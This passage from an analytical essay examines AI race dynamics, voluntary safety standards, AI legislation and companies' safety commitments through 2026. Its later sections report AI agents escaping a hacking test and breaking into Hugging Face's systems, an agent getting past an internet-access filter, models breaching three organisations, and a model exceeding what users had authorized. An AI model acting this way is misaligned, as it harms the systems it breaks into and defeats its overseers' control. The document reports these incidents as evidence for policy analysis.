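In the one-decision model, a party facing a 12% risk of losing control had to be at least 81% confident that its single rival would pause before it would pause itself. If there are five rivals who decide independently, and a defection by any of them is equally bad, each must be about 96% likely to pause for the party to be 81% confident that all five will. If each is 90% likely to pause, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

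Cheating also becomes more attractive as the number of players grows, because each player gains less from its own restraint while the temptation to defect stays the same. Dasdan attributes this point to the economist Thomas Schelling.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models races with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The players are teams competing for supremacy in some field of AI over a series of development rounds. A safe team pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, but runs a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Teams also earn some market income each round, and an unsafe team loses that round's income if it is found out. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous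 round.

If supremacy is close, the final prize is far larger than any other payoff. Two safe teams get 0.5 each, half the prize. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner, so it gets s(1 − r) on average and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams get half of s(1 − r) each. The next table shows four cases with s = 1.5. The names of the games do not come from Han and colleagues.

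| Risk of setback (r) | R | T | S | P | Game | How players end up behaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 | Deadlock | Unsafe, and better off for it |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe, and worse off for it |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 | Assurance game | Unsafe, and worse off for it |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 | Assurance game | Safe |

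Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if r > 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. Safe behaviour takes over only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires r > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone. In a short race, regulation for safety improves outcomes only in this zone. Above 78%, teams are safe without regulation. Below 33%, forcing teams to be safe would leave them with 0.50 each when they could have had 0.60.

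The 70% case is awkward for the coordination view because players who learn by imitation still end up unsafe, even though the game is an assurance game. Reassurance might be enough to prevent that at 70%, but not at 50%, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

With five teams, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%, since a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. The only unsafe team gives up its share of the prize, which is half with two teams but only a fifth with five, for a chance at all of it. So being the only unsafe team stops being tempting at a 67% risk with two teams and at 87% with five.

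In a short race, the chance of being caught doesn't affect any of these boundaries, because an unsafe team that is caught loses one round's income but keeps its chance at the prize. Detection matters only when supremacy is far off and income from each round matters more. Even then, detection can do harm. With the paper's standard values and no monitoring, players who copy their rivals drive out unsafe players once the risk passes 25%, but everyone would earn more by being unsafe until the risk passes 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range, and that more monitoring would make the players poorer.

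That advice depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. The model leaves out everyone else, and the worst outcome for a team is to end up with nothing. If an unsafe team also lost five times the value of the prize in a setback, a short race would be better without safety rules only at risks below about 3%, rather than below 33%. Stafford and Trager object that the model leaves out strategic choice and relies on something like natural selection to weed out unsafe developers, and that real failures affect other players too. Han and colleagues did test setbacks that spread to rivals and found the same boundaries for a short race. The objection about selection is harder to answer, because teams need many races to learn by imitation, and a race to superintelligence might happen only once.

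The usual answer to the problem of coordinating many developers is that an agreement needs only those who could reach a dangerous level of capability before the others could respond, and there may be few of them. Verification can raise confidence that each of these developers is complying, but it helps much less with a developer that nobody knew to inspect. The number of developers the agreement needs will also grow if the cost of entry falls.

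### Disagreement over the terms

A freeze on capability preserves whatever lead exists on the day it begins, so the leader will want it now and the laggard will want it later, even if both would prefer either freeze to none. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges analyses a similar problem, that of how developers could agree on designs that keep their AI systems from fighting each other. He uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. He argues that the agreement enforces itself once the players settle on an option, but that if the game repeats, each has a reason to hold out for a while for the option it prefers.

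Suppose an immediate freeze gives the leader 3 a round and the laggard 1, a later freeze gives them 1 and 3, and both get nothing while they argue. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting the immediate freeze gives the laggard 10 in total. If it is sure that the leader will eventually give way, it would rather wait up to ten rounds for the later freeze. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would wait only one. Patience therefore leads to long disputes as well as making retaliation a strong deterrent, as Fearon argued about treaties in general, and development continues during those disputes.

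A party that is far enough ahead may not want a freeze. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that if one side is the favourite to win, the game can be a deadlock for that side alone, meaning that it prefers a race to mutual restraint. In the one-decision model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a party with an 80% chance of winning has this preference when it estimates the risk of losing control at less than about 6%.

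Torges replies that today's developers know so little about who would gain from particular terms that the options look much alike to them, while the value of avoiding conflict is plain. They should therefore find it easier to agree than better-informed successors would. This is plausible for technical choices whose effects nobody can foresee, but less so for a freeze, since companies and governments usually have some idea who is ahead. Verification can't settle a dispute over the terms of a freeze, and it may make it worse, because declarations and inspections would show each side exactly where it stands.

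Compensation is more promising, but its form matters. Stafford and Trager consider a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race. A lump sum fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Regular payments also fail, because the leader has no reason to continue them once it is so far ahead that the laggard could no longer compete, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. They propose that the leader instead share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard giving up the most dangerous line of research. This keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader reneges, so the bargain can be self-enforcing even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

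Their precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that renounced the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this restraint and that critics blame civilian aid for spreading weapons technology. In their model, when the rewards of supremacy are high, such a bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is too far behind, it can't compel the leader to make a deal by threatening to resume racing.

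## Which shared safety standards hold without an enforcer?

A shared standard restricts rivals less than a freeze, because developers that adopt one can keep competing. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, divided standards into two kinds according to whether a company gains by dropping them. Network standards make products work together, as Wi-Fi does. Enforced standards make a company bear a cost that would otherwise fall on other people, as pollution limits do. Companies may need an institution to agree on a network standard but will keep to it without one, whereas they need an institution both to agree on an enforced standard and to keep to it.

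### A standard that pays and one that costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. Suppose 100 online services accept agents that use a common communication protocol, and each service is worth $1 million a year to a developer whose agents can reach it. Following the protocol costs the developer $5 million a year, so it makes $95 million. If it switches to its own protocol, which only 30 services support, it makes $30 million. The developer therefore has a reason to stay even if no one enforces the protocol. Leaving is more profitable only for a developer important enough that more than 95 services would support its own protocol.

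Suppose the protocol also requires an agent to get its user's permission before spending money, and this costs the developer $20 million a year because users find it tiresome. If services turn away agents that break the rule, the developer will follow it, since losing most of the services would cost far more. If services can't detect violations, the developer can use the protocol, ignore the rule and save the $20 million. Services must also want to turn the agent away. A bank that has to refund disputed payments probably would, but a shop that profits from hasty purchases might not. A costly safety rule in a compatibility standard can therefore hold without an enforcer only if the standard's other users can detect a breach and lose by it.

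Testing a model for dangers before release is different, because a developer's product works even if its rivals don't test theirs. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million in profit, and testing costs each of them $10 million. A developer that skips the tests reaches the market first and takes $20 million in profit from a rival that tests. Each untested model also costs both developers $10 million on average, because accidents put customers off AI in general.

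| One developer's profit ($ million) | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | R = 40 | S = 10 |
| Skips the tests | T = 60 | P = 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping the tests earns a developer an extra $20 million whatever its rival does, though both would make more if both tested than if neither did. The gain comes entirely from speed. If arriving first were worth nothing, a developer that skipped the tests would save $10 million and lose the same amount through accidents.

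### Where AI standards fall

Communication protocols for agents come closest to being self-enforcing. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024. Its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, although no law required them to.

Content provenance labels, which are records attached to a picture, video or other file showing whether AI made it, are only partly self-enforcing. Their format is a compatibility standard, because a label is of little use unless other companies' browsers and social networks can read it. But some users want pictures that pass for photographs, and a developer that labels everything may lose them to one that doesn't. A common format can therefore spread while many AI-made pictures carry no label.

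Common test formats, meaning shared software and scoring rules for testing models, save each developer the work of building its own tests and let customers compare products. But a developer whose model scores badly has a reason to leave out the result or report results from a different test instead.

Pre-release testing pays for itself when it finds faults that customers would notice. Developers gain much less financially from testing for dangers to everyone else, such as whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a bad result may delay the release.

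Developers have some interest of their own in securing model weights, the files that hold a trained model, because a thief gets an expensive product for nothing. But that interest doesn't justify every worthwhile upgrade. Suppose an upgrade costs $30 million a year and reduces the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost business and cost other people $1 billion. The upgrade is worth $20 million to the developer and $100 million to everyone else, so the developer won't buy it even though the total benefit is four times the cost.

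Cihon suggested, as a rule of thumb, that such standards need more outside pressure to become established the further a practice is from an ordinary sale. A customer can ask for test results on a product, but has little reason to ask how a developer guards a model it never sells. Cihon thought a costly standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

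### Making a costly standard pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would lead competing companies to develop AI responsibly. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Five changes therefore help cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from defecting alone (T), and a worse result when everyone defects (P). In the testing example, more trust isn't enough without a change in one of the payoffs, because skipping the tests gains $20 million at every value of p.

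The effect of a reward for testing depends on whether a developer can earn it alone. If customers pay an extra $25 million to each developer that tests, regardless of what its rival does, testing is always the better choice. But customers might pay the extra only if both developers test, because one careless company would ruin the whole industry's reputation. In that case, R rises to 65 and the other payoffs stay the same. This creates an assurance game, in which each developer needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will test before it tests too.

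Customers can reward individual developers for meeting a standard. Governments can buy only from developers that meet it, and large companies can require the same of their suppliers. Cihon's example of a standard that spread this way is ISO 14001, a set of rules for managing a company's effect on the environment. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Certified firms gain a better reputation, including with environmental regulators. Cihon conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and the number of certificates doesn't measure how much pollution the standard prevented.

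AI customers have a harder time judging safety. Askell and colleagues pointed out that buyers can't tell how safe a complex model is, and that its developer may not be able to either. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor substitute for testing if the first failure could be catastrophic.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can give developers a reason to prevent dangers that customers ignore. Suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, and the accident would do $400 million of damage to outsiders. A developer that had to pay in full would expect to lose $40 million by skipping the tests, twice the $20 million it would gain. But if it could pay only $150 million before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $15 million, and it would skip them. It would make the same decision if the accident were ten times worse, because it still couldn't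 pay more than $150 million. Askell and colleagues made this point about catastrophes in general, and added that some harms are too diffuse to trace to any one company.

An insurer can pay more than a single developer can, and Cihon noted that meeting a standard can lower a company's premium. But the insurer has to inspect developers. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, it makes carelessness cheaper, because developers no longer pay for their own accidents.

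A government can require companies to meet a standard before they sell in its market. A multinational may then find it cheaper to follow the standard everywhere, which gives it a reason to want its competitors held to the same standard. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban. International trade rules also press countries to base their product regulations on international standards, but they don't cover fundamental research, and Cihon found that few disputes under them had succeeded.

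Askell and colleagues thought that pressures like these explain why drug companies don't compete by cutting safety, even though they also value speed. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, and weakest if one company could leap far ahead, since it might gain the power to undermine its competitors before customers or courts could react. They were less sure that such a race would happen. Companies that enter a market later often do better than the first, and if that holds for AI, companies have less reason to rush.

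Since 2019 the compatibility standards have advanced more easily than the costly ones. That year, Cihon complained that standards bodies were concentrating on market efficiency and ethics, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) described their work in the same terms. But its source was Cihon's report, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed. Legislation may now be increasing pressure from customers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, advises companies that buy AI to discuss testing, security and incident reports with their suppliers, since proposed rules are likely to shape future contracts.

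### Chemicals and nuclear power

Responsible Care, a programme of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, was a large trial of a costly standard without an enforcer. The industry launched it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, and each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel members but had never done so for violating the codes, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could use.

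King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and sector. This gave each facility a score, in standard deviations, that they could track from year to year.

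Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox compared firms and 0.021 when they compared facilities, both statistically significant. They then controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the estimates depended on the few that joined or left during the period. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that membership did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

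In a second comparison, of total emissions, firms outside the programme increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members. They also found that companies with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some joined more for the programme's good name than for its codes. This evidence is limited because the models explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and addressed the problem that companies choose whether to join. They also concluded that the programme had been counterproductive.

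The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later brought in outside auditors. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. These figures include no comparison with non-members, the test the earlier programme failed.

The operators of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, told E&E that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to slides published by the Washington research institute CSIS,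 INPO takes the problems found in a bad inspection to the company's board, which may replace its executives, and a plant's rating affects the price and extent of its insurance. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox recount that it twice showed an assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

Insurance gives the operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power commentator who is scornful of the official regulator, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, in effect made the plants insure each other. He writes that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If an operator cuts corners, the others would therefore share the bill for a resulting accident, and its insurer can refuse cover.

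King and Lenox concluded that industry standards may need penalties from informed outsiders. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. INPO had far fewer members, and regulation had reduced competition between them. Every US plant joined, so its members can't be compared with US plants that stayed out. Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and one company's disaster would hurt the rest. But they compete hard for customers, as chemical companies do, and no arrangement makes each developer pay for the others' accidents.

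### What the law adds

AI statutes provide some of the outside pressure that Responsible Care lacked. The table lists the main sanctions in two laws in force, one about to take effect and two federal proposals.

| Measure | Who checks | Main sanction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |
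| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive incident reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending a model | Pending in Congress |
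| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Court order halting a model | Private draft |

New York has not yet been able to penalize anyone under its act. It is too early to tell how readily European and Californian officials will use their new enforcement powers, and the European Commission must let a company respond before fining it.

The size of the fines matters as much as whether they are imposed. In the testing example, a developer gains $20 million by skipping the tests, so a fine of $1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. That is the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The law's main duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million a year, so the maximum is less than a day's revenue for any of them. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million, which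 would deter it from skipping the tests if the chance of paying were above one in 30. If an early release were worth $500 million to it, the chance would have to be above 83%. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which may deter a large developer more than the fine.

SB 53's disclosure requirements give it more force than one would expect from its fines. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state can penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise to customers becomes a legal duty. But each developer still writes its own framework, much as each member of Responsible Care set its own targets, so the law discourages a company from breaking a strict promise but also gives it a reason to make a weaker one.

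Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois has introduced annual independent audits of developers' compliance, starting in 2028. Like any form of verification, the audits will deter breaches only if failing one has serious consequences for the developer.

European duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

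None of these bills is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they will share power with a Republican president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act by one of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan. The rewrite would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

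Anthropic's draft builds on the company's June 2026 framework, which applies only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. As Baker Botts summarizes the draft, covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce. Only that department could act to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

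A company that already pays for testing has a reason to want this, because its competitors would have to pay too. DuPont wanted a global ban for the same reason. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could remove some duties while adding others. Going through a judge protects developers from a hasty or political order, but it leaves less time to respond. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would be quicker, but would leave more to one official's judgement.

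## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Before any of these laws took effect, AI companies had promised to do much of what the laws require. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House attached no penalties and set up no monitoring, so the companies' only reasons to keep the commitments were their own interests and reputations.

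### The White House and Seoul commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, agreeing on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

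The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. The individual scores support this explanation. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, level with the lowest scorers in the September group. Being a large frontier developer seems to matter more than signing early, and such developers might have tested their models and reported on them even if they had promised nothing.

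The scores for particular promises varied much more than the averages for the two groups.

| Promise | Score across companies |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Label AI-made pictures and sound (the eight companies whose models make them) | 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with a government | 12.5% |
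| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

This pattern arises partly because some commitments demand less of companies than others. Reporting what a model can do advertises the model as much as it serves safety. The commitment to share information had an easier part and a more demanding one. All 16 companies had met the easier part, joining a forum, through their membership in a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

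Securing model weights is expensive, and customers can't see it. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks. The paper gives an average of 22.9%, but its individual company scores fit an average of 17%. However, a company scores only if it keeps a promise and also publishes evidence of doing so, so the method marks down promises that are kept out of public view. The average would be about 17% if 60% of companies protected their weights well and 28% of those described how, or if only 17% protected their weights and all of them described it. Companies have good reason not to publish details, since describing defences can help attackers, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. The low average is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about their security, but weak evidence that the security itself is poor.

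Rewards for reporting flaws are a better test because companies have to publicize them to attract reports. Yet half of the companies scored zero. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been inexpensive and visible, although that promise was vaguely worded. Companies tended to keep inexpensive, visible promises more often than expensive, hidden ones, but they could still fail to keep a promise that was inexpensive and easy to check if it brought in no business.

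At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. So about 60% of the signatories had kept the promise to publish a month after the deadline. However, publishing a framework takes little effort and doesn't show whether a company would stop developing or deploying a model that reached its limit.

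### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its systems advanced faster than it could put those protections in place.

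Version 3.0 dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

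OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help from another.

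Both companies are treating restraint as an assurance game, in which holding back is worthwhile only if others hold back too. Anthropic is right that one company's pause removes little of the danger if its rivals are close behind. But a pledge that depends on a lead doesn't bind a company very tightly, because it applies only when the company can pause without falling behind. Suppose a safety problem takes three months to fix. A company that is six months ahead can stop to fix it and still lead by three months, while a company that is one month ahead would end up two months behind.

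OpenAI's clause could in principle deter a rival from skipping safeguards to gain a month, because the rival would lose that lead if its competitors then skipped theirs. But OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, so the rival can't be sure it would lose the lead. The clause could also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards after one does. Suppose three developers all have safeguards rated 80 out of 100, and one drops to 50. If the other two have clauses like OpenAI's, they can drop to 51 and still be more protective than the first. The least careful developer then roughly determines how protective all three are, which is what Anthropic said it feared from pausing alone.

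A company can also revise its own commitments without needing any outside party's agreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, four revisions after the one that removed the pause. Revisions can strengthen or weaken a policy.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026 both companies stopped some of their work anyway, without waiting for their rivals to agree to do the same.

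In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after lifting that hold.

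A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide how long the pause lasted.

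Days later, OpenAI reportedly went further and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorized (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

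These episodes suggest that a company can stop even when it is racing competitors. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for the sake of other people, because in each case its own system had already misbehaved or failed a test, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a public danger. The companies also faced legal risk. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California later sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control".

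Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $200 million and reduces by ten percentage points the chance of an accident that would cost it $3 billion. The pause saves the company $300 million on average, so it is worthwhile whatever rivals do. If the same improvement took six months, the pause would cost $2.6 billion, and the company would not stop. A pause like this is self-enforcing only while the company expects it to save more than it costs. The pauses whose length companies disclosed lasted weeks. The companies also supplied most of what is known about what they stopped and why, so outsiders had little way to check it.

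### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluators credible. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control over what they publish, and for AI companies not to own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.

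Anthropic acted first. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish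 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi concludes that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge.

Other critics focused on whom the evaluators can talk to. The evaluators cannot access Slack, where employees message each other, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that such assessments have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three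 safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the original pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those investigators had six days on site in total and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged their reliance on agents.

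A narrow scope does the most harm when the company helps to choose it. Suppose evaluators can examine 30% of a company's work and would find 80% of the problems there. If the problems are spread evenly, they will find 24% of the total. But if the company knows where its worst problem is and agrees to a scope that excludes it, they will not find it. Apollo's terms offer some protection against concealment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

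### The White House Accord

Six companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

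Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company's external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, who may be slow to act on a finding that would delay a product. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

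As of early December 2026, the main deadlines had not yet passed. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. OpenAI has said its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the Accord.

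These deadlines make some breaches easy to spot. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to learn whether the auditor sees enough and whether the company fixes what the auditor finds, and those are the parts that could block a release.

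### What would make a promise bind?

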